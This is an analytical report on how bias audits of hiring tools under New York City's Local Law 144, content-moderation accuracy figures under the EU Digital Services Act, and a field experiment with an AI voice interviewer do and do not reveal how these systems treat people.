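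Getting the data was often the hardest part. The employer has to commission the audit, but the vendor usually holds the records, and the law doesn't require the vendor to hand them over. Some vendors refused or relied on non-disclosure agreements, though pymetrics, another vendor, cooperated with the researchers who audited it. One auditor said the city's guidance barely mentioned how to choose the data, so a dishonest auditor could pick rows that gave excellent results.

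One client had no data on gender and assumed that half of its applicants were women, because about half of the US population is. If the client applied the same split to the people it selected, the impact ratio would be 1.00 regardless of whom the tool selected.

Clients sometimes reacted to bad results with disbelief, then despair, and finally acceptance. Applicants hardly featured in these accounts. One interviewee, who helps companies prepare for audits, said that a candidate's needs differ from a company's and that satisfying both was not the auditors' job. This is understandable, since companies pay for the audits and applicants don't, but it gives the person choosing the data little reason to ask what an applicant would want to know.

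### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. Gerchick works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on discrimination in hiring, but the team published its data and code. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a published audit, although an industry report found that more than 98% use software to track applications. Much of that software may be exempt, so the gap doesn't show how many companies broke the law.

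In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, alone or combined with sex. The 53% figure can mislead because one small group can be enough to include an audit in it, as the 17 women in the smallest group would be in the city's CV-screening example. When Gerchick and colleagues treated the comparisons by sex, by race and by both as separate sets of results, 23% of the sets included a ratio below 0.8.

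The data were often a bigger problem than the ratios calculated from them. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, but the rule allows auditors to pool records from several employers. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose one employer's cutoff selects 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.40. If the other employers in the pool select 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women, the pooled rates are 50% and 47%, and the first employer can lawfully post a ratio of 0.94.

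Readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer whose website they were on. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to share some results. Pooling data across employers could explain this, but a JetBlue applicant would not know whether the results described JetBlue's own hiring.

Another 16% of reports used test data. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores can't show whether the tool is biased. They put about half of every group above the median, so the ratios will be close to 1 if the groups are large. Another set of test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

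Some auditors and vendors nonetheless drew confident conclusions. One auditor stated whether each tool had "passed" various standards, including in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

### Applicants of unknown sex or race

In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. In several audits, applicants with this information missing far outnumbered the rest. The law requires auditors to count the applicants with missing information but leave them out of the ratios.

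Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference they could make. Suppose the tool selected *s* of the *n* applicants known to be women, and *x* more applicants are of unknown sex. If all *x* were women, the women's true selection rate would lie between two extremes:

s / (n + x) ≤ women's selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

At the lower extreme, the tool rejected all of the unknown applicants, and at the upper extreme, it selected all of them. In a hypothetical case, it selected 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. The table keeps the men's rate at 50%.

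| Assumption about the 50 unknown applicants | Women's selection rate | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the official audit | 40/100 = 40% | 0.80 |
| All women, none selected | 40/150 = 26.7% | 0.53 |
| All women, all selected | 90/150 = 60% | 1.20 |
| 25 women, none of them selected | 40/125 = 32% | 0.64 |
| 25 women, all of them selected | 65/125 = 52% | 1.04 |

The official ratio of 0.80 just meets the four-fifths rule. The true ratio could be anywhere from 0.53, far below the threshold, to 1.20. At 1.20, women would be the most selected group and the men's ratio would be 0.83.

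Across the published audits that gave enough information, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 on this method. But Gerchick and colleagues warn that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group, and present the bounds as a demonstration. They also tried a milder assumption, used in the last two rows of the table, that the unknown applicants have the same mix of sexes and races as the known ones. This reduced the share to 28%. They thought this assumption was also unlikely to hold, since people who decline to state their race or sex may differ from those who state it.

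The 28% figure is therefore more reasonable to quote than the 70%, although neither is an estimate of how many tools actually fall short. Both include cases where the tool rejected every unknown applicant, which would be very strange. The method also holds the men's rate fixed, so it doesn't give a strict worst case. If the unknown applicants were 40 women whom the tool rejected and 10 men whom it selected, the ratio would be 0.52.

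Auditors could reduce this uncertainty with little extra work, because the employer knows whether the tool selected an applicant even when it doesn't know the applicant's sex. Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing the selection rate for people of unknown sex or race, which the law doesn't require. If the tool had selected 20 of the 50 applicants of unknown sex, the women's ratio would still be 0.80 even if all 50 were women.

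Such calculations don't help much for very small groups. In the city's CV-screening example, 250 applicants were of unknown sex or race. If all of them were Native American or Alaska Native women, that group's ratio could be anywhere from 0.05 to 1.84.

### Employers with no published audit

Applicants have to find an audit before they can use it. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits as job seekers would. In October and November 2023, the students checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After verifying the results and contacting employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had reports and 12 had notices.

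The students found the search frustrating. They clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average, and only 31% of the documents they thought might be audit reports actually were. The sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so other parts of the job market may differ.

Wright and colleagues argue that nobody outside these companies can know whether the roughly 95% of employers without a published audit were breaking the law. An employer might not use such a hiring tool, or might have decided its tool is exempt. It might also be unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or hiding a bad result. The researchers call this situation "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool was not covered.

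The published audits looked reassuring. Wright and colleagues counted 386 ratios, of which nine were below 0.8. They report that 96% were above 0.8, although their count implies almost 98%. They suspect that employers mostly publish good results. Auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule, and several said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

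Employers have a financial reason not to publish an audit. A missing audit could cost an employer at most $547,500 a year, if the city fined it $1,500 every day. A published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a federal investigation or a private lawsuit, which might cost much more. Excluding small groups also removed about 20% of the ratios, mostly those for Indigenous applicants.

The 96% figure and the later finding that 53% of audits had a low ratio can both be true, because Wright and colleagues counted ratios and Gerchick and colleagues counted audits. An audit in the city's format has 23 ratios, three of which equal 1 by definition because they belong to the most selected groups. If each of the other 20 independently had a 4% chance of being below 0.8, 56% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. This calculation only shows that the findings are compatible, since real ratios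 are not independent and the later study covered a longer period and many more tools. Still, it suggests that an employer could quote the first figure and a campaigner the second without either misreporting the evidence.

### Enforcement since 2023

The department relies mainly on complaints to enforce the law. An applicant won't know to complain if she never learns that software ranked her, and if she finds no audit, she can't tell whether the employer needed one. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and found that it had received two complaints about hiring tools in that time.

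The Comptroller's report of December 2025 called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The report criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's checks on employers. The state's auditors phoned 311, the city's information line, to test how it handled complaints about hiring tools. Most of their calls were misrouted, and Christa N'dure, writing on the employment site Employsome, puts the share at 75%. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that applicants were satisfied.

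The department's checks on employers were no better. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department found one problem among 32 companies where the state's auditors found 17 possible violations. The auditors' count is tentative because they faced the same uncertainty about which tools the law covers. The violations concerned audits, publication and notices, so catching all 17 would not have established whether any of the tools treated applicants unfairly.

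The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the department agreed to adopt most of them, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI conducts bias audits under the law, including the HireVue audits with repeated results, so it stands to gain if employers expect stricter enforcement. In August 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation still cited the Comptroller's findings as a development for employers to watch.

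New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also requires a public report on how algorithmic tools, including those covered by Local Law 144, affect employees. The report could address what the bias audits leave out, such as whether people think the tools judge them fairly, but it adds nothing to the audits themselves. In Illinois, by contrast, the outcome itself can break the law, because the state's amended Human Rights Act has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026.

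### The case for disclosure

Defenders of Local Law 144 can reply that its purpose was to make information public, not to ban biased tools. Applicants could then avoid bad tools, employers would worry about their reputations, and a market for auditing could develop. If the city had set a pass mark in 2021, it might have chosen the wrong one, since the four-fifths rule is itself a rough convention. One auditor compared the law to the first pancake, which usually turns out badly but has to be made before the others.

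There is some evidence of benefits inside companies. Auditors told Groves and her colleagues that the law had led clients to document their systems and given non-technical staff a reason to ask about them. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using hiring tools of this kind for jobs in New York City. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to change the industry by making employers measure outcomes and discuss whether they need the software at all. They add that using algorithms less doesn't necessarily reduce discrimination, because the recruiters who take over may be biased too.

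The defence reasonably describes the law's purpose, but the law has done worst at disclosure. Trained students struggled to find the reports, and few employers had published one. Publishing a bad ratio puts pressure on an employer because it can lead to a lawsuit, which is also why the employer will prefer not to publish it. Better enforcement would help only with employers that admit their tools are covered.

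Wright and colleagues would therefore require an audit of any system that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data, however much weight the employer claims to give it. Gerchick and colleagues would make employers register an audit with the city before using a tool. Either change would make it much harder for employers to hide a bad result by declaring the tool exempt or leaving the report unpublished.

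Applicants would still lack the figures to compare a tool with human recruiters. Someone who reads that a tool has an impact ratio of 0.75 for people like her may prefer to have a person read her CV, but employers don't have to publish the ratio for their recruiters, which could be 0.95 or 0.60. Wright and colleagues recommend requiring employers to report on human review as well.

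## The accuracy figures that platforms publish about content moderation

Large platforms routinely publish figures about moderation, whereas employers in New York could mostly avoid publishing anything about their hiring tools. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) dates the platforms' first detailed enforcement reports to 2018 and 2019, when no law required them. The European Union has since made such reports compulsory. But the platforms chose the original figures, and few of those figures show how often a moderation decision is right.

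### What the usual figures tell each party

| Figure | What the platform counts | Who learns something from it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removals | Posts it took down or restricted | Regulators and researchers, about the scale of enforcement | Wrongful removals, and violations left up |
| Proactive rate | Share of those posts that it found before a user reported them | Managers, about how far the platform depends on user reports | Violations nobody found |
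| Prevalence | Estimated share of views that went to rule-breaking posts | The average reader | Who saw the posts, and how bad they were |
| Appeals | Requests to reconsider a decision | People whose posts disappeared | People who didn't bother to appeal |
| Reversals | Decisions the platform changed | The same people, about their chances | Mistakes nobody contested |

The proactive rate is the easiest to misread. It is the share of removed videos that the platform found without a user report, not the share of violations it caught. In the last quarter of 2025, TikTok removed about 175 million videos worldwide, roughly 0.5% of uploads, with a proactive rate of 99.1%, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. Suppose users post 1,000 videos that break the rules. Software finds 300, user reports lead to the removal of 3 more, and 697 stay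 up. The proactive rate is 300/303, or 99%, while recall, the share of violations removed, is about 30%. A platform could reach 100% by ignoring every user report, which would leave up abusive videos that their targets had reported.

A low proactive rate is ambiguous too. An early Facebook statement on the website of the Santa Clara Principles, a set of recommendations on transparency in moderation, gave proactive rates above 95% in many policy areas but only about 52% for hate speech and 15% for bullying and harassment, where context matters more. The low rate for bullying could mean that the software was bad at recognising it or that Facebook acted readily when people reported it.

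Prevalence is more informative because it includes violations that the platform failed to remove. Facebook estimates it by sampling views of content and having people label what was on the screen. An abusive comment seen only by its target and ten of her friends adds eleven views to a total in the billions, so it barely affects prevalence, however much it frightened her. The measure is useful to users who want to know how often they will see abusive or other prohibited content, and to advertisers who worry about what appears beside their adverts.

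Reversals of moderation decisions can count for or against a platform. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) presents almost 50 million reversals in two years as a gain for users. The people who got their posts or accounts back did gain, but most of those reversals presumably corrected a mistake, and nobody outside the platforms knows what share of all mistakes was reversed.

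### Counts and judgements of correctness

Davy, who works at the Oxford Internet Institute and was previously a data scientist on the trust and safety team at the design company Canva, divides content moderation figures into two kinds in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*. Operational metrics count what happened on the platform, such as removals, complaints and appeals. Evaluation metrics, such as precision, recall and prevalence, also require a person to judge which posts really broke the rules.

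In his example, Meta's actions against adult nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled in one quarter in late 2024, to 66.6 million. Users might have posted more of it, Meta's software might have become better at finding it, or the software might have started removing innocent pictures. The number of successful appeals more than doubled, so at least some of the extra removals were probably wrong, even though the total number of appeals stayed level. The counts don't show how many were wrong, because most people never appeal and some groups appeal more readily than others.

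Estimates of precision for nudity from before and after the jump would have settled much of this. Meta released its first precision estimates in December 2025, so Davy's statement that it doesn't publish them is out of date. But the figures it announced cover Facebook and Instagram as a whole and date from a year after the jump, so they don't answer his question.

Leaked documents showed that Meta had internally estimated that 10% of its advertising revenue came from scammers. Meta replied that the leak gave a selective view. Meta publicly reported removing over 159 million scam adverts in 2025, 92% of them before anyone had reported them. The internal estimate, even if rough, would be more useful to a person deciding whether to trust an advert on Facebook, because it concerns the scams that got through.

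Precision and recall measure how faithfully a platform applies its own policy, because evaluators use that policy to decide which posts are violations. If the platform decides to permit a certain insult, posts containing it stop being violations, and leaving them up no longer lowers recall. If it bans a harmless word and deletes every post containing it, all those deletions count as correct. Davy argues that recall reflects users' right to a safe experience and precision their freedom of expression, but this is true only within the platform's rules. A target of abuse and a user who lost a post may both object to the policy itself, and neither metric measures whether the policy is a good one.

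### The 2019 advice to Facebook and the problem of ambiguous posts

Facebook received similar advice years earlier from a group it had set up. The Data Transparency Advisory Group, chaired by Tracey Meares and Tom Tyler of Yale, consisted of outside experts in measurement, statistics, criminology and governance. Princeton SPIA (2019) discloses that Facebook paid the members, though they were not employees. They reviewed how Facebook calculated its metrics and could question its engineers, but had no access to user data and did not audit the data behind the figures.

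The group found the existing metrics reasonable and comparable to the crime statistics that governments publish. The first of its 15 recommendations was to publish accuracy rates. The second was to publish appeals and reversals separately, because reversal rates "should not stand in as the sole public metric of accuracy".

Facebook thanked the group and agreed with its calls for more transparency in *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019). Plumb's more detailed response, *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019), was more guarded. Facebook would carry out five recommendations, explore six, and look for alternatives to the other four. It agreed to release figures on appeals and restored posts, but did not agree to release accuracy rates because of what Plumb called "ambiguous" content, meaning posts that reasonable people might judge differently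 even with the rules in front of them. If they can't agree whether a post breaks the rules, the company can't easily say whether removing it was a mistake.

The studies of labellers showed that people do disagree, but that is a much better reason to publish precision carefully than to withhold it. Suppose reviewers recheck 1,000 removals. They agree that 850 were right and 50 were wrong, but can't agree on the other 100. Precision is then between 85% and 95%, depending on how one counts the disputed posts. A platform could publish that range and the share in dispute, and readers would learn something useful about both its accuracy and its rules.

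Davy replies that Facebook already used such metrics internally. It had also been publishing prevalence estimates, which required its staff to label ambiguous posts too.

Ambiguity causes more trouble for prevalence and recall than for precision, because violations are so rare among the posts left up. Suppose 1 post in 1,000 breaks the rules, and labellers mistake 1 permitted post in 1,000 for a violation. In a random sample of 100,000 posts, they will find the 100 real violations and about 100 false ones, so their estimate of prevalence will be 0.2%, twice the true figure. If the classifier caught 60 of the real violations and correctly ignored the false ones, its recall will appear to be 60/200, or 30%, when it is really 60%. Platforms therefore have a fair reason to be cautious about recall, but a weaker one for withholding precision. Facebook withheld precision for six more years while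 publishing prevalence, which is more sensitive to labelling errors.

Several of the other recommendations would have helped people whose interests the existing figures neglected.

- The group wanted prevalence as a share of posts as well as of views. Plumb described the first as a measure of how much rule-breaking material people produce and the second as a measure of how much they consume. Facebook replied that its samples were designed around views, that a few posts attract most of the views, and that counting posts would require a separate labelling effort.
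- It wanted figures that took account of how serious a violation was. Without them, a death threat and a mild insult count equally if equal numbers of people see them. Facebook compared this to the difficulty of measuring the severity of crimes.
- It wanted prevalence for subpopulations. Facebook saw the value of this but doubted that its sampling method allowed it.

The most radical suggestion was to check reviewers' decisions against users' understanding of the rules. Facebook rejected this as a measure for running the company. Its research suggested that users often didn't know the rules, and few of their reports led to action, partly because of organised mass reporting. Those are good reasons not to let users' reports decide what gets removed. But the comparison could have shown how far Facebook's decisions departed from what its users expected, which none of its published figures showed.

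### Where the Digital Services Act got its metrics

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to publish a report on moderation at least once a year. Very large platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must do so twice a year. The reports cover orders from governments, notices of illegal content, moderation on the platform's own initiative, complaints and their outcomes, and the use of automation. Article 15 requires "indicators of the accuracy" and the possible error rate of automated moderation. Very large platforms must break these down by language and state how many moderators they have for each language.

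Davy thinks legislators mostly wrote existing corporate practice into law. The European Commission held a public consultation between June and September 2020, while it was drafting the DSA, and asked companies that already issued transparency reports which metrics they included. The answer options, which Davy reproduces in a screenshot, closely resemble the moderation counts that the law later required. Some companies, including Facebook, suggested other ways of choosing metrics, but he sees little sign that their suggestions changed the result.

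The questionnaire supports Davy's account of where the list came from, but less clearly his account of why it survived. A drafter might have kept the items because asking companies what they already count is a sensible way to find out what they can count. The law also went beyond existing practice with its duties on moderators' languages and on accuracy. According to Zornetta (2024), in *Is The Digital Services Act Truly A Transparency Machine?*, platforms had previously given vague information at best about the size of their moderation teams, and detailed disclosures about automation were uncommon. Still, Davy's criticism holds for most of the list. If the drafters had started with what a target of abuse or a wrongly suspended user needed to know, they would hardly have ended up with so many counts of removals.

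### An error rate made from appeals

The DSA did not define accuracy, so platforms defined it for themselves. Zornetta found that Google checked samples of decisions. X reported overturn rates for all suspensions, which made it hard to tell how accurate its automation was. Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat mostly described their systems in words. TikTok clearly defined its error rate as the share of removed videos and adverts that it reinstated after an appeal, and its accuracy rate as the share that stayed down.

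TikTok's definition is easy to apply but greatly understates mistakes. Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts, 100,000 of them wrongly. One in ten of the people affected appeals, and 80% of those appeals succeed.

- Wrongful removals: 100,000, a true error rate of 10%
- Appeals against them: 10% of 100,000, or 10,000
- Successful appeals: 80% of 10,000, or 8,000
- Reported error rate: 8,000 / 1,000,000, or 0.8%

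The platform would report an accuracy of 99.2%, although only 90% of its removals were right. In general, if it reinstates only posts that it removed wrongly:

reported error rate = true error rate × share of wrongful removals appealed × share of those appeals that succeed

Improving the appeals process therefore makes the platform look worse. If the platform made the appeal button easier to find and 40% of the people affected used it, the reported error rate would quadruple to 3.2% with no additional mistakes. If it made the button harder to find and only 1% appealed, the rate would fall to 0.08%.

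The same data can also produce an estimate that is too high. Suppose another 10,000 people appeal against correct removals, and all of them lose. The platform now has 20,000 appeals, of which 8,000 succeeded, so 40% of appeals led to a reversal. That overstates the error rate, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. The same decisions can thus yield 0.8%, 10% or 40%, and readers can't tell which kind of figure they are looking at unless they know how it was defined.

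TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025), a summary of its fifth report, gives the same accuracy as the example, 99.2%, on 27.8 million removals in the first half of 2025. The match is a coincidence and doesn't show that a tenth of TikTok's removals were wrong. But if TikTok was still using its early definition, the figure doesn't rule that out either. The company presented the rise from 99.12% in the previous half-year as an improvement in precision and consistency, but a slight fall in the number of people who appealed would also have raised the figure.

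### What became comparable in 2026

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) replaced this variety with a common template. Platforms must report accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content, with separate rows for each type of system, such as each classifier. They must also explain their method, justify their choice of indicators, and give a measure of users' exposure to illegal or rule-breaking content. One example of such a measure is the content's share of all views, which is very close to prevalence. These requirements go further than Davy suggests in writing that the regulation settled the format and left the definitions of the metrics alone.

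Most complaints about moderation come from people who want a post restored, but one count in the template includes targets of abuse who want a post taken down. For this count, platforms must state how many people complained because the platform had refused to act on their notice of illegal content.

The instructions are still loose in places. They require precision and recall only for automated removals, so a platform need not report its human reviewers' mistakes. Platforms need to report differences between demographic groups only "where possible". The instructions don't specify who should judge whether a removal was right, or how large a sample to check. The phrase "recall for automatically removed content" is also odd, because recall depends on the violations the system left up as well. One platform might look for those by labelling a random sample of everything posted, while another might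 only run its classifier on old test cases. The second method is cheaper and would probably miss new kinds of abuse, yet both results would go into the same cell.

The first reports in the new format covered July to December 2025 and were due by the end of February 2026. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) says that anyone can now easily compare the volume of decisions across platforms in areas such as cyber violence, the protection of minors, and scams. These counts help researchers see where platforms direct their effort, but they don't measure how well a platform moderates. A platform may remove twice as many scams as its rival because it is more vigilant or because more scams are posted there.

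The new precision scores are harder to compare, even if every platform calculates them honestly. A platform that lets its software remove only obvious spam should score higher than one whose software also removes hate speech, although the second might protect its users better. Platforms also have different rules, so a score of 97% on one platform measures agreement with a different standard than 97% on another.

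TikTok's sixth report shows how hard it can be to compare even one platform's figures from one report to the next. It lists about 112 million removals, four times as many as the fifth. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* points out that the new total includes comments for the first time in a DSA report. Social Media Today links the growth to TikTok's larger audience and better detection, but the audience had grown by only about 5%. Automated systems handled 93.8% of the violating content without human review, and TikTok said that 97.6% of their decisions were "confirmed as correct".

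TikTok's reported error rate rose from 0.8% to 2.4% in six months, probably because the two figures measure different things. The new one covers only automated decisions, and TikTok may also have changed how it identifies mistakes. If so, the higher figure could be the more accurate one. Applied to all automated removals, it implies about 2.5 million wrongful removals in the EU in half a year. Its reliability depends on who confirmed the decisions and how. If people rechecked a random sample, 97.6% is a real estimate of precision. If TikTok counted every decision that survived an appeal as correct, the figure has the same flaw as before.

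The Commission also expects the template to help expose inconsistent reporting. Under the DSA, platforms must submit a record of each moderation decision, with the reasons for it, to a public database. The database's categories now match those in the reports. Earlier research suggests that such checks are needed. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, compared 353 million of these records with the platforms' own reports and found many inconsistencies, most of all at X. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, note that X described its moderation in the database as entirely manual while acknowledging automated tools in its reports. They also analyzed 439 million records and found that platforms made the vast majority of decisions automatically. Shahi, Tessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database*, looked at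 1.58 billion later records and found that the problems persisted. For instance, X had reported no delay between publication and moderation for any post.

Comparing the two sources can reveal where a platform contradicts itself, but not where it makes the same mistake in both. Neither source includes the posts that the platform wrongly left up. The database also omits each post's language, so researchers can't use it to find out whether speakers of Maltese, for example, fare worse than speakers of English.

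Some experts doubt that better reporting forms will lead to better information. At a workshop in October 2025, before the new reports appeared, 30 lawyers, researchers, campaigners and regulators examined the documents that platforms had published under the DSA. Verfassungsblog's *Hack the DSA* (2025) reports that they concluded platforms had attended to the form of reporting and neglected its substance. The participants asked for consistent methods and time periods, but warned that a rigid template could encourage "cosmetic compliance". That risk is real, but without a template, platforms had already published accuracy figures that nobody could compare.

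### What the independent audits test

The DSA also requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit each year. The audit must assess whether the platform has met its legal duties, including the duty to report. In principle, an auditor could also draw a random sample of posts, judge them afresh and publish the platform's precision and recall, but the law does not require this.

Zornetta examined the first 19 audits, published in late 2024. Accounting firms did most of them, and Ernst & Young alone did nine. To check the transparency reports, auditors typically read documents, interviewed staff and compared a sample of the published figures with internal records. Some also tested individual moderation decisions, but the test was whether the platform had followed the required procedure. Most of the 19 audits relied heavily on material the platform supplied.

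In these checks, only 12 of the 19 services fully complied with the basic reporting duty in Article 15. The auditors of Zalando, an online fashion shop, applied the company's own methods to its internal data and got different numbers from the ones it had published. LinkedIn had not documented the systems behind its report well enough for its auditors to reach a conclusion. X failed partly because its report omitted error rates and safeguards for its automated systems.

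TikTok passed its audit on Article 15, even though its error rate at the time counted only successful appeals. Auditors judged Facebook and Instagram partly compliant, but the faults Zornetta lists concern restrictions on earning money from posts and missing breakdowns for business content, not the lack of a numerical accuracy rate. An auditor could apparently fail a platform that gave no error rate and pass one that gave a rate that was far too low. This is a defensible reading of the law, which asked for "indicators" without defining them. But a user who reads that an independent auditor approved TikTok's reporting could easily conclude that the auditor had confirmed its accuracy.

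The new template gives auditors more to check, since a platform must now describe how it calculated precision and recall. Auditors could repeat the calculation or have their own reviewers relabel part of the sample. Relabelling would be far more valuable, because it would test the platform's judgement as well as its arithmetic. KPMG, which carried out three of the first audits, notes that the shopping platform Temu and the pornography site XNXX had not published an audit by December 2025, although both had qualified as very large platforms in 2024.

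### Meta's figures since January 2025

In January 2025, Meta decided to remove fewer posts by mistake, which gave it a reason to publish the accuracy rate that Facebook had declined to release in 2019. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Meta said publishing the measure would hold the company accountable for making fewer mistakes.

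Meta reported its mistaken removals as a share of two different totals. About 1 in 10 removals was a mistake, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 pieces of content produced were wrongly removed. Both figures are accurate, and Meta deserves credit for publishing them together. Even the smaller rate can mean a large number of mistakes, because users produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content in the quarter. If the total was 200 billion and Meta wrongly removed 0.05% of it, Meta made 100 million mistaken removals in three months.

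Two things limit what these figures can show about the policy change. First, Meta published no precision figures for the period before January 2025, so outsiders can compare these only with its statement that mistakes in the United States had halved. Second, raising thresholds tends to improve precision but lower recall. Meta chose to report precision, which its new policy was designed to improve, and announced no figure for recall.

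Prevalence is the best published evidence of the harm, though Meta and its critics can interpret it differently. It changed most for violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Period | Prevalence | Meta's main explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter of 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and partly the effort to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Better training and new workflows for the reviewers who label the samples |
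| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |

A critic can say that people's exposure to violent content more than doubled in the year that Meta relaxed its enforcement. This fits what users told the three campaign groups, although the groups' survey was mostly about hate. Meta can answer that much of the rise came from reviewers learning to spot violations they used to miss, in which case the older figures were too low. The published numbers aren't enough to tell how much of the rise was real, but Meta could find out at modest cost by having its newly trained reviewers relabel a sample from late 2024. If they found a prevalence near 0.15%, the critics would be wrong about the trend, but users would have seen far more violent content in 2024 than Meta reported.

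Mistakes didn't fall steadily either. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for what Meta called a very brief period. Meta's summary described the rate of mistakes as otherwise consistent, which would not have matched the experience of people who lost posts because of the bug.

In March 2026, Meta said that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect this. AI can label far larger samples than people can, which might make it possible to estimate prevalence for smaller languages or particular groups of users, as the experts asked in 2019. But Meta is also moving its enforcement to more advanced AI models, and if similar models do both jobs, they will tend to make the same mistakes. For example, if neither recognises a new coded insult, the enforcement model will leave the posts up, the measurement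 model will label them harmless, and the published prevalence will stay low while the people targeted see the insult every day. Meta can guard against this by having people label part of each sample without seeing the model's labels, and by publishing how often the two sets of labels differ.

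## Field experiments and before-and-after studies

Meta's published figures couldn't show how much of the rise in violent content came from its new policy and how much from better-trained reviewers. A comparison group helps separate such causes. If a firm randomly assigns job applicants to a human or an AI interviewer, the two groups should otherwise differ only by chance, so a clear difference in hiring probably comes from the interviewer. A before-and-after study is weaker evidence because other things change in the meantime.

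In both field experiments and before-and-after studies, someone has to choose which outcomes to compare, and the easiest choice is whatever the operator already records. A large trial could show conclusively that a hiring tool improves retention without anyone asking whether rejected applicants were considered fairly.

### An AI interviewer at a recruitment firm

In spring 2025 PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm owned by the outsourcing company Teleperformance, had an AI voice agent interview people applying for customer service jobs in the Philippines. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) covers 70,884 applications. The firm randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones: 40,103 to the AI, 13,557 to a human recruiter and 13,396 to a choice between the two. The AI used the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants that it was an AI. Applicants then took a language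 and reasoning test. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to make an offer, so the experiment tests the AI only as an interviewer.

The table compares the two groups that had no choice, and lists the parties that probably care most about each outcome.

| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Who cares most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | Recruitment firm, applicants |
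| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | Recruitment firm, its clients, applicants |
| Still employed a month later | 4.62% | 5.42% | Recruitment firm, its clients |
| Willingness to recommend the firm, out of 10 | 8.84 | 8.97 | Recruitment firm |
| Felt discriminated against because of gender | 5.98% | 3.30% | Applicants, equality regulator |
| Median days from interview to offer decision, for remote applicants who started work | 2.58 | 6.69 | Recruitment firm, applicants |
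| Applicant refused to go on talking to an AI | – | 5% | Applicants |
| AI system failed during the interview | – | 7% | Applicants, recruiters |

Applicants assigned to the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start and 17% more likely to be in the job a month later. Per 1,000 applicants, that is about 10 more offers, 10 more starters and 8 more people still employed.

The whole gain in these figures comes from getting more people into the job, since recruits who started work were about equally likely to stay a month after either kind of interview. Of the 763 people who started after a human interview, 626 (82.0%) were still there a month later, compared with 2,172 of 2,653 (81.9%) after an AI interview. Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that AI-interviewed people who accepted an offer and started work were 6% more likely to stay for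 30 days. In the paper, that 6% refers to everyone who accepted an offer, including people who never turned up.

Recruiters knew who had conducted each interview, so part of the rise in offers might reflect how they judged the AI's interviews. Among applicants who came in person, they scored the AI's interviews 2.01 out of 3 on average and their own 1.90. The AI also covered more topics, 6.8 on average against 5.5, so recruiters may have had more information to judge by. If they had been too generous, more of the people hired after AI interviews should have dropped out early, and that didn't happen within the first month.

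The evidence on applicants' views is thinner. The firm emailed a survey to 19,200 applicants, and 14% completed it. Respondents rated the two kinds of interview about equally for stress, comfort and fairness, but found the AI less natural. Reports of gender discrimination almost halved with the AI, although only 22 people in the human group reported any. People who hung up on the AI, or whose call crashed, may have been less likely to fill in the survey. The hiring results include them. Jabarian and Henkel compared everyone assigned to each group, so a failed call counted against the AI.

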